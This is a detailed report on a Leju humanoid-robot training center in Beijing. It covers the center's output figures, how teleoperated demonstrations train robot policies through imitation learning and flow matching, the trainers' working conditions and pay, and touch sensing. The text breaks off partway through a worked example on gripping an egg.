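The 1,000 interactions are probably not the same as records. Over a year they add up to 25 million, three times the number of records. According to Hou, all of Leju's sites together produce nearly 25 million records a year, so if each interaction were a record, the Beijing center would account for the company's entire output. A thousand records of 36 seconds would also take ten hours a day, with no time to put objects back between them.

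An interaction is probably something smaller, such as one grasp and one placement. If a robot records for 3.2 hours a day, 1,000 interactions would last about 11.5 seconds each, close to the ten-second average of a demonstration in Humanoid Everyday. One record would then contain about three interactions, which in Zhao Ran's exercise might mean putting three pieces of fruit into the box.

Zhu used another unit in the Global Times report, which credits the center with about 15,000 "training exercises involving atomic skills" in more than 600 scenarios. At 1,000 interactions per robot per day, 100 robots would complete 15,000 interactions in little more than an hour, so each exercise must be a batch of recordings. A scenario must also be much narrower than one of the 16 settings, perhaps a single task with a particular set of objects.

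These are guesses, because none of the reports defines its units. It is also unclear whether failed attempts count, whether the hours include recordings that staff later discard, and whether the newer figures also cover phases one and three. The largest gap is between what the center can produce and what it has produced. Leju's main public dataset contains just over 1,000 hours from all its sites, which the Beijing center should be able to record in six days. *LeTools*, the website for Leju's development software, describes a robot-control model that the company trained on 680 hours of teleoperation, or four days' output at the same rate.

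Leju sells data to AI companies and data traders, so it has a good reason not to publish most of it, but less reason to hold data back from its own model. Perhaps it trained the model before the center reached full speed. Or perhaps only a small part of the 5,000 hours a month is good enough to use, which would make the headline figures much less impressive.

### The same figures in Hebei

Several foreign reports give nearly identical figures for a Leju center in another province. El.kz's *China opens ‘robot schools’ to train humanoids for factory and logistics work* (2026) places it in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei. The article repeats the district government's figures for area, settings, yearly output and skills, along with a 95% success rate, but its unit of area mixes square feet and square meters. It also lists the same exercises: returning empty boxes, sorting materials and packaging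 products. Mugglehead's *China builds robot training centres to push humanoids into real-world jobs* repeats most of this and gives the location only as Hebei.

The Shijiazhuang site that El.kz says has the highest output in the country is almost certainly the Beijing center under the wrong name. Shijingshan and Shijiazhuang look alike in English, and in Chinese both begin with the character for "stone." A separate site with that output would also have appeared in both December 2025 descriptions of Leju's network, but neither includes it. Aliyeva lists the sites connected to Beijing as Suzhou, Jinan, Hefei and Zhengzhou, and China Daily counted Jinan as the third center of its kind, after Beijing and Suzhou.

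The mix-up may have started in South Korea. Mugglehead's article includes a figure of 566 million yuan in robot sales linked to training centers in three other provinces. eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* has the same figure and credits it to Chosun Biz, a Korean business news site. Humanoid Guide's article on the Hebei center also goes back to a Korean report. El.kz took its version from the American website Interesting Engineering.

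Leju has helped build nine training grounds, and one of the smaller ones could be in Hebei. The province does have a training ground in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Technicians there also steer robots with handheld controllers, but *Robots undergoing training in diverse range of fields* (Chen, 2026) reports that the site belongs to a different company, China Xiongan Group Digital City Technology.

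## How recordings become a robot skill

Engineers turn recordings into skills through imitation learning, training a policy to reproduce the trainer's actions. Leju used the simplest form, behavior cloning, to train a control model on 680 hours of teleoperation. *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, a 2026 technical report that Leju published under its formal name, Lejoin Intelligence, describes the training in detail.

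### Copying the trainer

For training, a demonstration is a list of pairs, each consisting of an observation (what the robot sensed at one moment) and an action (the command it received at that moment). In Leju's 680 hours of demonstrations, an observation is three camera images plus 16 numbers, which give the positions of seven joints in each arm and the opening of each gripper. The action is 16 target values for the same joints and grippers, in the same order. At ten pairs a second, Leju's 58,780 demonstrations contain about 24.5 million pairs. The average demonstration lasts 42 seconds, close to the 36 seconds that the Beijing center's output figures imply.

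The policy is a formula, f, with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training searches for the parameters that bring the policy's actions as close as possible to the trainer's. A common measure of the remaining difference is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖f(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

L is the loss and N is the number of pairs. For pair i, oᵢ is the observation, aᵢ is the trainer's action and f(oᵢ; θ) is the policy's action. Each action is a list of numbers, and the double bars with the square give the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Σ adds the results for all the pairs.

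Suppose a very simple policy observes only the distance from the gripper to an apple, and its action is how far to move the hand in the next tenth of a second. It has one parameter, w, and multiplies the distance by it. A trainer has demonstrated three movements:

| Distance to apple (cm) | Trainer's movement (cm) | Policy with w = 0.05 | Policy with w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
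| 20 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss | – | 1.13 | 0.03 |

The training program starts with an arbitrary w, calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, changes w a little and repeats. In this example, w would settle just below 0.1. Leju's model has 6 billion parameters instead of one, but the program adjusts them in the same way.

The trained policy also works at 15 centimeters, a distance nobody demonstrated. At 60 centimeters it would move the hand twice as fast as the trainer ever did, which might knock the apple over. Policies are much less reliable outside the range of their demonstrations.

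### Why small errors grow

A policy can leave that range through its own mistakes. If it moves the gripper a centimeter too far left, the next camera image differs slightly from those in the recordings. This makes the next action more likely to be wrong, which can take the gripper further off course. The loss does not measure this drift, because it compares actions only in situations the trainer reached.

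Suppose a task takes 40 seconds, and the policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, it would spend an average of 0.4 decisions per attempt off course. If it never recovered, a third of attempts would go off course at some point, and the average would be about 70 decisions. For a task twice as long, the average would rise to about 250.

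This also happens with real robots. In *From Foundation to Application*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LingBot-VLA 2.0, the general-purpose model on which Leju built its own. A robot using it cleaned a stove in 10 of 15 attempts from its usual starting position, but in only 6 of 15 when the team moved that position by up to 10 centimeters. π0.5, a competing model from the American company Physical Intelligence, dropped from 9 successes to 5. Fifteen attempts is a small sample, but both models succeeded four fewer times after the change.

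Leju's engineers also compared versions of a model saved at different points in training. The version with the lowest copying error on recorded data was repeatedly not the one that worked best on the robot. One likely reason is that this error measure gives every moment equal weight. A five-millimeter error hardly matters while the arm crosses empty space, but it can ruin a grasp.

### Chunks, recoveries and corrections

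The simplest remedy is to make fewer decisions. Leju's model predicts a chunk of 50 actions, enough for five seconds, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the model processes new images. A 40-second task then takes eight decisions instead of 400. But the robot cannot react within a chunk, so if a cup slips after one second, the arm continues as planned for another four.

Another remedy is to record recoveries. A trainer can start with the gripper in a bad position, or miss an object and try again, so that the policy has examples of correcting errors. The Beijing center keeps its recordings of failures, which may be useful for other models, but Leju trained this model only on successful demonstrations. Reviewers sent back any in which the arm hit something, because the policy would have learned to copy the collision. An automatic filter also removed demonstrations of unusual length,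 which probably included some good recoveries, since a second attempt takes extra time.

To correct the policy's mistakes, a trainer watches it control the robot and takes over when something starts to go wrong. Engineers then add the trainer's actions to the data and train the policy again. This produces examples of the situations the policy gets into, but someone has to supervise the robot throughout.

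In reinforcement learning, the robot practices by itself and receives a reward, such as one point for each apple that ends up in the box. Training makes the actions that led to rewards more likely. The robot can therefore find a better method than the trainer's, whereas pure copying doesn't encourage it to look for one. But practice on real robots takes a lot of human work. Tsinghua IIIS, a research institute at Tsinghua University, points out that people have to reset the scene, watch the robot and deal with its failures.

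Even testing takes a long time. Leju compared four models on 25 tasks, giving each model 15 attempts at each task. Those 1,500 attempts, at up to three minutes each, could take as much as 75 hours of robot time for testing alone. Lejoin Intelligence says the bottleneck is this testing time rather than computing power.

### From an instruction to joint commands

Leju's model is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. If someone tells the robot to put the apple in the box, the following happens:

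1. The robot sends its three camera images, the positions of its arms and grippers, and the instruction to a nearby workstation. The model runs there because it needs a powerful graphics processor.
2. Software shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels and divides it into 64 patches. It converts every patch and every piece of the instruction into a list of numbers.
3. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, relates the patches to the words. It has already learned from images and text on the internet what apples and boxes look like, so the robot's trainers do not have to teach it that.
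4. A second network, the action expert, combines the result with the positions of the arms and produces a chunk of 50 actions. With 16 numbers in each action, that makes 800 numbers.
5. The robot's software fills in the gaps between actions, turning ten commands a second into 100. A separate controller carries them out and keeps the robot balanced.
6. After five seconds, the robot sends new images and the process starts again.

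#### Turning noise into movement

A network trained to minimize mean squared error has trouble when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose there is a cup in front of the apple. In half the demonstrations the trainer moves the hand 10 centimeters to the left of the cup, and in the other half 10 centimeters to the right. The prediction with the lowest error is the average of the two, which sends the hand straight into the cup.

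Leju's model avoids this with flow matching, a method that Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, explain for the first version of LingBot-VLA. During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk of actions, A, and a chunk of random numbers, ε, and mixes them:

Aₛ = sA + (1 − s)ε

The number s sets the proportions. At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the value of s and the observation, O. It has to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the demonstration. Its loss is the average of

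‖v(Aₛ, O, s) − (A − ε)‖²

where v is the network's prediction. For a single number, let the trainer's action be 10 and the noise be 2. At s = 0.25 the mixture is 4, and the correct prediction is 8.

To produce a new movement, the model starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each covering a tenth of the predicted change. In this example, the number would go from 2 to 2.8, then 3.6, and so on to 10. All 800 numbers change together, which helps the actions in a chunk form one smooth movement.

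With the cup in the way, the first prediction still points between the two routes. Once the numbers drift slightly to one side, they more closely resemble the demonstrations on that side, and the later steps move them further toward it. The random starting point therefore determines whether the hand goes left or right, and the hand usually avoids the cup. Diffusion, an older and closely related method, also turns noise into actions step by step, but its network is usually trained to estimate the noise.

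### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Nobody trains such a model on a single task from the start. Pretraining on large, mixed data provides general abilities, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set. Leju's model went through four stages, the first two carried out by other companies:

| Stage | Data | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language pretraining | images and text from the internet | to recognize objects and relate them to words |
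| Robot pretraining | about 60,000 hours from 20 kinds of robot and from people | general patterns of movement |
| Industrial retraining | 680 hours of 100 tasks, all on Kuavo robots | Kuavo's body and common factory work |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 to 15.5 hours of one task | that task |

Robbyant, a company in China's Ant Group, carried out the robot pretraining. The 60,000 hours include 10,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. The total happens to match the Beijing center's projection for a year of recording. But Wu, Wang and colleagues began with about 90,000 hours of robot data and kept only 50,000, discarding recordings with jerky motion, blurred video or hardly any movement. If the center's projection counts raw recordings and the same share is usable, about 33,000 hours a year would remain.

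To combine recordings from so many robots, Robbyant gave every action 55 slots, each with a fixed meaning. Arm joints take 14 slots, the position and orientation of the hands take 14, fingers take 12 and grippers take 2. The other 13 are for the waist, head and base, including four spares. A robot without fingers leaves the finger slots empty. This fixed layout avoids the mismatched numbers of Open X-Embodiment.

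The last stage produces a separate model for each task, so a factory that wanted one robot to do three jobs would need three models, or one less specialized model that might fail more often. Leju Robotics' project page, *KUAVO-VLA-1.0*, argues that the industrial retraining makes this manageable because a new task then typically needs far fewer demonstrations. That is plausible, but Leju's published comparison does not test it, because every model received the same demonstrations for each task.

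### The brain and the cerebellum

The "brain" in Chinese accounts corresponds roughly to the vision-language-action model. Robbyant uses the word in its marketing, as in AgriTechTomorrow's *Robbyant Open-Sources LingBot-VLA as a “Universal Brain” for Robots*. Some brains have two parts. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes models that do everything in one network from hierarchical ones, in which a planner breaks a job into basic actions and a separate policy carries them out. The "cerebellum" corresponds to the controller that carries out the model's commands.

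The division is less clear in practice. Hou describes the cerebellum as working out the joint movements for grasping and pouring, but in Leju's model the brain sets the targets for all 14 arm joints and leaves the legs entirely to the controller. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, choosing actions and controlling the joints. In these terms, Leju's brain chooses the actions and also sends targets to part of the joint control.

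#### Why dancing is easier to simulate

Most walking controllers developed recently learn by reinforcement learning in simulation. A simulated robot earns points for moving at the requested speed and loses them for falling or wasting energy. It can fall thousands of times without damage, and one computer can simulate many robots at once. With 4,000 copies, an hour of simulation provides more than five months of practice. Engineers vary the friction of the floor and the weight of the robot so that the controller also works on a real robot, which never quite matches the simulated one.

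A robot learns to dance in a similar way. It receives a recorded human dance as a reference and earns points for staying close to it. The recording supplies the choreography but not the motor commands that keep a robot of a different weight and shape from falling over. The robot learns these by trial and error.

For walking and dancing, the simulator mainly has to model the robot's body and the ground, and a program can easily calculate the reward. Handling objects is harder to simulate, as Goldberg pointed out. Datayuan gives the example of picking strawberries, where a robot needs repeated trials to find the right force. Rewards are also harder to define for a job such as folding a shirt neatly. A trainer's demonstration avoids both problems, because the trainer folds a real shirt and already knows what a neat fold looks like.

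The boundary is not fixed. Developers also simulate object handling, and reinforcement learning can improve a policy that began by copying people.

### An experiment with twelve policies

In *LocoManiLab* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested how well imitation works when a humanoid has to walk and handle objects. The team, led by researchers at China Telecom's AI institute, built 234 tasks in simulated homes and offices. As in Beijing, operators used headsets and hand controllers to record demonstrations, but the robot, a Unitree G1, was simulated. They recorded 51.5 hours in total.

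The team trained twelve policies on 100 of the tasks. Half of these tasks were short, such as opening a drawer, and half combined several steps. The policies made 20 attempts at each familiar task and 10 at each of the 134 new ones. All twelve policies used the same controller, SONIC. The table gives success rates for five of them, including the best performer in each column. XR-1 comes from Xiaomi, DM0.5 from the Chinese company Dexmal and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. The team included Diffusion Policy, a simpler imitation-learning method, as a baseline.

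| Policy | Familiar tasks | New tasks in familiar rooms | New tasks in new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 80.2% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
| DM0.5 | 77.9% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 68.2% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| π0.5 | 67.7% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 14.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The best policies had learned the tasks people demonstrated, but they failed at most of the others. That drop is too large to be due to chance, although the ranking in the last column is uncertain because it covers only 11 tasks.

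#### Human and generated demonstrations

The team also tried to replace some of the human work. For one source, called synthesis, software generated whole-body movements and kept those that completed the task. For another, called augmentation, it took a single human demonstration and varied its timing and starting positions. GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 learned 20 tasks from different combinations:

| Training data | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
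|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Synthesis only | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Augmentation only | 58.2% | 51.7% |
| Teleoperation and synthesis | 71.8% | 85.2% |
| Teleoperation and augmentation | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| All three | 46.2% | 84.5% |

Human demonstrations were the best single source for both models, and adding generated ones rarely helped. For GR00T N1.7, adding both kinds cut the success rate almost in half. However, the team did not use equal amounts of data from each source, so a large quantity of generated movements may have outweighed the better human ones.

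This supports the Beijing center's use of human trainers more than its use of real robots. The operators in the experiment controlled simulated robots, which cost much less than a hall full of Kuavos. It is unclear whether their demonstrations would also work for a real robot, because the team recorded 50 new demonstrations of each task on a real G1 for its hardware tests.

In those tests, three policies tried to open a refrigerator, carry a cup and move boxes from a conveyor. XR-1 succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, GR00T N1.7 in 16, and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict how a scene will change, in 14. The order was the same in simulation, though the two-attempt gap between second and third place is small.

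#### Different controllers

Changing the controller also affected the results. With GR00T N1.7 on short tasks, a controller called ALMI had the highest success rate, but the robot fell more often with ALMI than with SONIC, even in attempts that counted as successes. SONIC also used the least power, which the success rate doesn't measure either.

The team used reinforcement learning to improve Kimodo, the program that generated the synthetic movements, and it helped most with getting into position. Success at approaching a target rose from 9% to 99%, while success at closing things rose only from 73% to 82%. Closing had less room to improve, but the result fits the general pattern that moving around is easier to learn in simulation than handling objects.

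### What Leju has published

Leju tested its finished model on 20 factory tasks from the industrial retraining and five new ones from a public collection. The model succeeded in 48.3% of attempts overall, compared with 16.3% for LingBot-VLA 2.0, which was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations of each task but without the industrial retraining.

Leju's model had an advantage on the factory tasks because its retraining had already included their demonstrations. It went through them 30 times in total, against 20 for LingBot-VLA 2.0. The five new tasks are a fairer test. On these, Leju's model had a success rate of 42.7%, against 25.3% for LingBot-VLA 2.0, but its rate was higher on only two tasks, lower on two and equal on one. It completed a larger share of the steps on all five. The retraining therefore seems to help with new tasks, although five are too few to say how much.

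In one task, the robot had to squeeze a toy chicken four times and put it down. It could squeeze the chicken well enough, but it never completed the whole task in 15 attempts. The model receives only the current images, and those after the second and third squeezes look almost the same, so it has no good way to count.

Leju Robotics has released the model on its *LET-KUAVO-VLA-1.0* download page, which requires users to share their contact information. Leju also provides code with its older public dataset for training two smaller kinds of policy, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Robbyant used recordings from Kuavo 4 Pro robots to pretrain both versions of LingBot-VLA. After fine-tuning on 100 tabletop tasks, the first version succeeded in 16% to 18% of its attempts on a Kuavo, depending on whether its training included depth information.

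Leju says operators recorded the 680 hours on Kuavo robots in industrial settings, but it does not name the sites, so it is unclear how much of this data came from Shijingshan. The Beijing center trains the same robots on similar sorting and packing tasks, so it probably contributed some of the recordings. Leju has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the center's data, which would be the most direct measure of what the center adds.

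## The people who train the robots

Robot companies used to have their own engineers record demonstrations. Zhang Qinfeng, who ran phase one of the Shijingshan center, says in Haixia Dushi Bao (2025) that engineers' time became too expensive once robots needed large-scale training. Companies now hire people just to steer the robots, under titles such as data collector, robot trainer and robot teacher.

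### Who gets the job

Zhang's first 30 or so trainers included people who had worked in telecommunications and real estate, along with students from North China University of Technology in Beijing. Fudi Luo, a full-time trainer at the Leju site, used to teach art, according to All About Industries. Zhang Yusong, another trainer there, told Hou that the job does not require much education. Stamina and a background in mechanics or computers help.

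More is known about the trainers at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, a state-funded training ground. *00后在“机器人幼儿园”带娃* (Zhu, 2025) describes them as students and recent graduates in their twenties. Qu Qiongbin, born in 2003, studied AI at a vocational college and joined through campus recruitment in April 2025. Two interns from another college were teaching a robot to pick up parcels and hoped to stay after graduating.

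The center had just over 30 trainers that December. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports 70 in March. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports 40 in November, with an average age of just over 20, though it may describe a different site in the city.

For short-term work, recruiters care more about an applicant's body than about qualifications. Huxiu's *给机器人打工了一天，我们体验上了AI时代最魔幻的工作* (2026) follows someone who applied to steer a two-armed robot part-time. More than 20 people attended the group interview, where recruiters asked about height and weight, checked that applicants' hands would fit the standard data gloves, and asked whether a virtual-reality headset would make them sick. Almost everyone passes this kind of interview, and a trial shift decides who stays.

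### The working day

New trainers at Shijingshan can work alone after one or two days of preparation and become fully proficient in about a month. The Standard reports that each robot has its own trainer. Luo describes a typical day as eight hours of the same movements. "The robot doesn't know what fatigue is, but I do," she jokes. Zhang Yusong compares the work to teaching a toddler, since the robot learns from demonstration and correction rather than explanation.

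A trainer in Hubei told Zhu that teaching a robot to hand a customer a tray with two drinks takes a month, with hundreds of repetitions a day. CCTV Finance (2026) describes a trainer who makes oatmeal with a robot about 300 times a day. Over eight hours, that is one attempt every 96 seconds, including the time to put everything back.

Operators at the startup IO-AI Tech steer humanoids through factory and shop work, partly to get the work done and partly to collect data. Will Knight called this a new kind of blue-collar work in *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a June 2026 report for WIRED. The controls are easy to learn. When Knight tried them in Shenzhen, he was disoriented at first because the robot's movements differed slightly from his own, but after a little practice he could stack a shelf. Other operators there use their whole bodies. Knight watched one take a shirt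 off a hanger and fold it in a mock apartment while a small Unitree humanoid copied every movement.

SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) is gloomier. It retells a January 2026 report by the news site Rest of World about a Shanghai startup where hundreds of young workers wear headsets and exoskeletons and fold clothes, stack blocks or open and close a microwave door hundreds of times. The name "cyber-laborers" comes from one of them, a 20-year-old computer science student who works there part-time and finds it "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring." SiliconANGLE also applies the name to the staff in Beijing, but neither Luo nor Zhang Yusong uses it in their published interviews.

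Most accounts mention boredom and tiredness, though some trainers get used to the boredom. Qu also found the work dull at first, but enjoys moving between the Hubei center's 23 settings and seeing a robot master something new. The most detailed complaints about physical strain come from people who wear cameras and grippers instead of steering a robot. One told Beijing Daily that holding up both arms for dozens or hundreds of repetitions left them sore and numb. Trainers who steer robots with hand controllers also hold their arms up, so they may well have the same problem.

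### Three and a half usable hours

Chen Wenhai, a 23-year-old trainer at the Hubei center, gets only about three and a half hours of usable data from an eight-hour day. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026) says Chen spends the rest correcting movements and repeating attempts.

Strict rules are one reason so many attempts fail. In the oatmeal exercise, the robot must not jerk or freeze. Each task also has a time limit, and recordings that exceed it do not count. The exercise is finished when there are at least 1,000 valid recordings. At 300 attempts a day, that would take four days if every attempt succeeded. If half failed, it would take seven, which fits Zhang Qinfeng's estimate that teaching a robot a skill takes at least a week.

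Dong (2026), in *数据“采矿人”的兴起和物理AI“淘金”的降本博弈*, interviewed an intern who wears recording equipment at a data factory in Shanghai. The intern is there for about 11 hours a day, but the daily target is five hours of recordings. That is 45% of the time, almost the same share as Chen's 44%. Collectors have to rest after half an hour of continuous recording, and the network connection sometimes fails.

The Hubei center's total output suggests that Chen's figure is higher than average. The center produced about 100 usable hours a day in March 2026, or 1.4 hours for each of its 70 trainers. It had only 46 robots, so some trainers may have had to wait. But even 46 people recording for three and a half hours each would have produced 161 hours. Perhaps Chen's figure includes recordings that the center's reviewers later reject.

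At 8 million records a year, each robot at the Beijing center would similarly record for about 3.2 hours per working day, or 1.6 hours for each of the 200 trainers. There are two trainers for every robot, so they probably take turns or work in shifts, and some may spend part of their time preparing scenes.

### Pay and contracts

None of the reports from Shijingshan gives the trainers' pay or describes their contracts. The closest figures come from other employers and from an older occupation, "AI trainer," which involves managing data and testing AI products at a computer. The Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau publishes a median salary for that occupation.

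| Work | Pay (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time teleoperation, 9:00 to 18:30 | 200–250 a day | Huxiu, June 2026 |
| Internship at a data factory in Shanghai | 4,000–5,000 a month | Dong, September 2026 |
| Advertised permanent job, including teleoperation | 8,000–12,000 a month | Dong, September 2026 |
| AI trainer in Beijing (median) | 104,000 a year, or about 8,700 a month | Beijing Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau, September 2024 |

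Pay seems to depend more on the type of contract than on the task. The part-time shift pays 21 to 26 yuan an hour, including breaks. The internship pays 17 to 21 yuan an hour, assuming 22 working days a month. The permanent job would pay 45 to 68 yuan an hour for an eight-hour day, with social insurance, housing-fund contributions and weekends off. Its real hourly rate may be lower, because Huxiu reports that overtime is normal in such full-time jobs.

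Companies often outsource data collection instead of employing collectors directly, according to Wang Huijun, who runs a data company in Shanxi province (Hu, 2026, *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*). Each middleman can take a share of the pay. A collector who found work through an agent told Beijing Daily that they earned 15 yuan an hour and took home 147 yuan for the day after insurance, which implies about ten hours of work. Some people hired directly by staffing companies earned 200 to 300 yuan for five to eight hours.

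Pay for the simpler work has already fallen. According to *我在深圳，给机器人当“老师”，月入八千* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, people in Shenzhen who record themselves with head-mounted cameras used to earn 8,000 to 10,000 yuan a month. After companies standardized the work and began paying by the hour or by the piece, their pay dropped to between 6,000 and 7,000. Wang Huijun expects data collection to move to smaller cities, where rent and wages are lower. Moving 100 robots is harder than moving cameras, but Leju already has training grounds outside Beijing and could expand those instead.

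### Are trainers replacing workers?

Companies that sell the technology say openly that they want robots to take over human work. IO-AI Tech is helping Jack Sewing Machines, which makes equipment for clothing factories, train two-armed robots to iron shirts. An executive from Jack told WIRED that the robots could join an existing production line and do work that people now do by hand. Carson Lin, who supplies robot data in the manufacturing city of Dongguan, pays factories to let him record there. He tells the owners that trained robots will one day work in their factories, according to Rest of World.

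Factory workers who record their own jobs may be training their own replacements. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras on the job and that many fear losing their jobs. The trainers in Shijingshan mostly put other people's jobs at risk. Luo gave up teaching art, and the robots at her center learn to sort parcels and pack boxes. Her own job is at risk because nobody needs to demonstrate a task again once a robot has learned it. She will have work only as long as Leju has new tasks to teach and does not find a cheaper way to record them.

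Wang Qiang of Leju argues that robots will fill assembly-line jobs that few people want because the work is monotonous and physically demanding. Fortune (2026) links China's orders for humanoids to an aging population and rising labor costs. China had more than 320 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, so the labor shortage is likely to get worse. So far, humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

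China also has graduates who can't find work. One camera wearer in Shenzhen took the job after a month at home, when none of her applications had led anywhere. Lin Yihan, another recent graduate there, sees no real difference between this work and tightening screws in a factory, except that it pays slightly more. If factories can't find people for monotonous jobs, it is a little odd that training robots to do them starts with more monotonous work, such as folding the same shirt hundreds of times. But the training centers offer young people a way into a growing industry, which an assembly line does not.

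It is uncertain how far a career in robot training can lead. Zhang Qinfeng says that training humanoids requires at least several dozen occupations, including data labelers, quality managers and algorithm engineers. After their internships, some students in the first group could do more complex work, such as data analysis, and the center was willing to offer them jobs. This is the best evidence for a career path, though it comes from the manager who was hiring. CCTV Finance's example of a career in the field is an algorithm engineer with a master's degree who came from the self-driving industry, not a former trainer. The Shenzhen article describes camera work as a job with no promotion and no technical skills to build on.

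The recruitment platform Zhaopin found that job postings across the humanoid robot industry, including those for engineers, rose 409% in the first five months of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The number of job seekers rose 396%, so competition for each job hardly changed. The number of trainers is still small. SiliconANGLE reports that about two dozen centers were fully operational in January 2026. If each had 100 trainers, that would be about 2,400 jobs nationwide.

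Training robots is now an official occupation in China. On September 9, 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments added 11 occupations to the national list, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). One is the "embodied intelligence robotics application technician," which has two specialties, data collector and robot trainer. A Xinhua article on the World Internet Conference's website (2026) had called "humanoid robot trainer" the official title in June, three months before the occupation was listed.

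*Digital, green professions lead list of updated jobs* (Li, 2026) reports that the ministry expects the new list to bring vocational training closer to what employers need. That could make the job more skilled. IO-AI Tech's cofounder Si Chin says teleoperation is already catching on in some vocational schools. But neither Li nor Xinhua mentions any new rules on pay or hours. Five days before the announcement, Gao Shaolong, the head of a Beijing data company, told Beijing Daily that the industry still needed common standards and better protection for its casual workers.

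## Phase three: touch and robots of many makes, March 2026

Phase three opened on March 27, 2026, and adds touch sensors and robots from several manufacturers. Leju's robots in phase two learn mainly from camera images and joint positions. Tashan Technology, a Beijing company that makes the touch sensors, leads the project with Beijing Shijingshan Science and Technology Innovation Co. Xinhua photographed a staff member working with a robot there on March 17, so training had started before the opening.

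BCCCI reports that the center has more than 100 robots of dozens of models. They practice in mock homes, hotels, supermarkets and factories. Engineers pick a robot that suits the task and try the task in simulation first. Dong Jianqiang, who heads Tashan's training platform, says the real robot then trains for about a week before it goes to work. According to Guo and Wang, human operators record the demonstrations on the real robot.

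Simulation can easily show whether a robot can reach a shelf or whether its arms will collide, but it is less reliable for contact with objects. *他山科技成为英伟达最新数采设备触觉传感器服务商* (The Beijing News, 2026) reports that Tashan has tried to improve this by building a model of its sensors for Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. A week on the real machine is plausible for one well-defined task, because teaching a skill in phase one took at least that long. Dong does not say how often the robots succeed afterward.

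### What cameras miss

The engineers at phase three focus on what they call the "last centimeter," the moment when a hand reaches an object. Cameras are least useful then, because the fingers hide the spot they are touching and an image does not show how hard they are pressing or whether the object is about to slip. Once a slip is visible, it may be too late to stop it. An object that comes loose falls about five centimeters in a tenth of a second, the time between two actions in Leju's model.

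Zhao Haonan, the chief technology officer of the touch-sensor company Qianjue Robotics, describes these problems in Zhou's *机器人补上“最后一厘米”，触觉的战争打响了* (2026). Zhao also says that a dexterous hand without touch is just a fancy clamp. Zhao has touch sensors to sell, and the claim is exaggerated, because robots without them can already sort parcels and put fruit in boxes. The case for touch is stronger for handling fragile objects and fitting parts tightly together.

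### How a touch sensor works

Tashan's sensors measure capacitance, the amount of electric charge that two conducting plates store for each volt between them. For two flat plates, it is

C = εA / d

where A is the area in which the plates overlap, d is the gap between them and ε depends on the material in the gap. In a typical touch sensor, this material is soft. If a finger presses a one-millimeter gap down to 0.9 millimeters, the capacitance rises by 11%, and the sensor converts the change into a force.

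A sideways pull slides the upper plate over the lower one, which changes the overlap area A instead of the gap d. With several small plates underneath, the overlap grows on one side and shrinks on the other, so the sensor can also measure the direction of the pull. The electric field extends slightly beyond the surface, so the sensor can detect an object just before contact.

Tashan's 2025 brochure says its sensors can distinguish forces as small as 0.01 newtons, about the weight of a one-gram paper clip, and can identify more than 30 materials without touching them. These figures come from Tashan's own laboratory. A newer sensor also measures temperature, from −40 to 120 degrees Celsius, according to Liu Lishan's *清华、北航校友创办，北京触觉感知企业完成股改* (2026).

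The number of measuring points varies greatly between robot hands. A two-fingered gripper in RoboMIND 2.0, the dataset discussed below, has four. Each records the force pressing into the surface, and the strength and direction of the force along it. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2025) describes a hand that senses touch over 70% of its surface, at a resolution of 0.1 millimeters.

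The simplest way to give a policy the touch readings is to add them to the list of joint positions. Two of the RoboMIND grippers produce 24 readings at each moment, so a policy that received 16 numbers for its arms and grippers would receive 40. During training, it can learn which readings came before the trainer tightened or loosened the grip.

The policy also has to read the sensors often enough. If it produced actions in five-second chunks, as Leju's model does, it would usually detect a slip too late. A robot that relies on touch needs shorter chunks or a separate controller that adjusts the grip between readings.

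### Gripping an egg

An egg of 60 grams weighs about 0.59 newtons. When two fingers hold it from the sides, friction has to carry that weight. Each finger must therefore press with a force F of at least

F = W / 2μ

where W is the weight and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the fingers grip the shell. If μ is 0.4, each finger has to press with 0.74 newtons.

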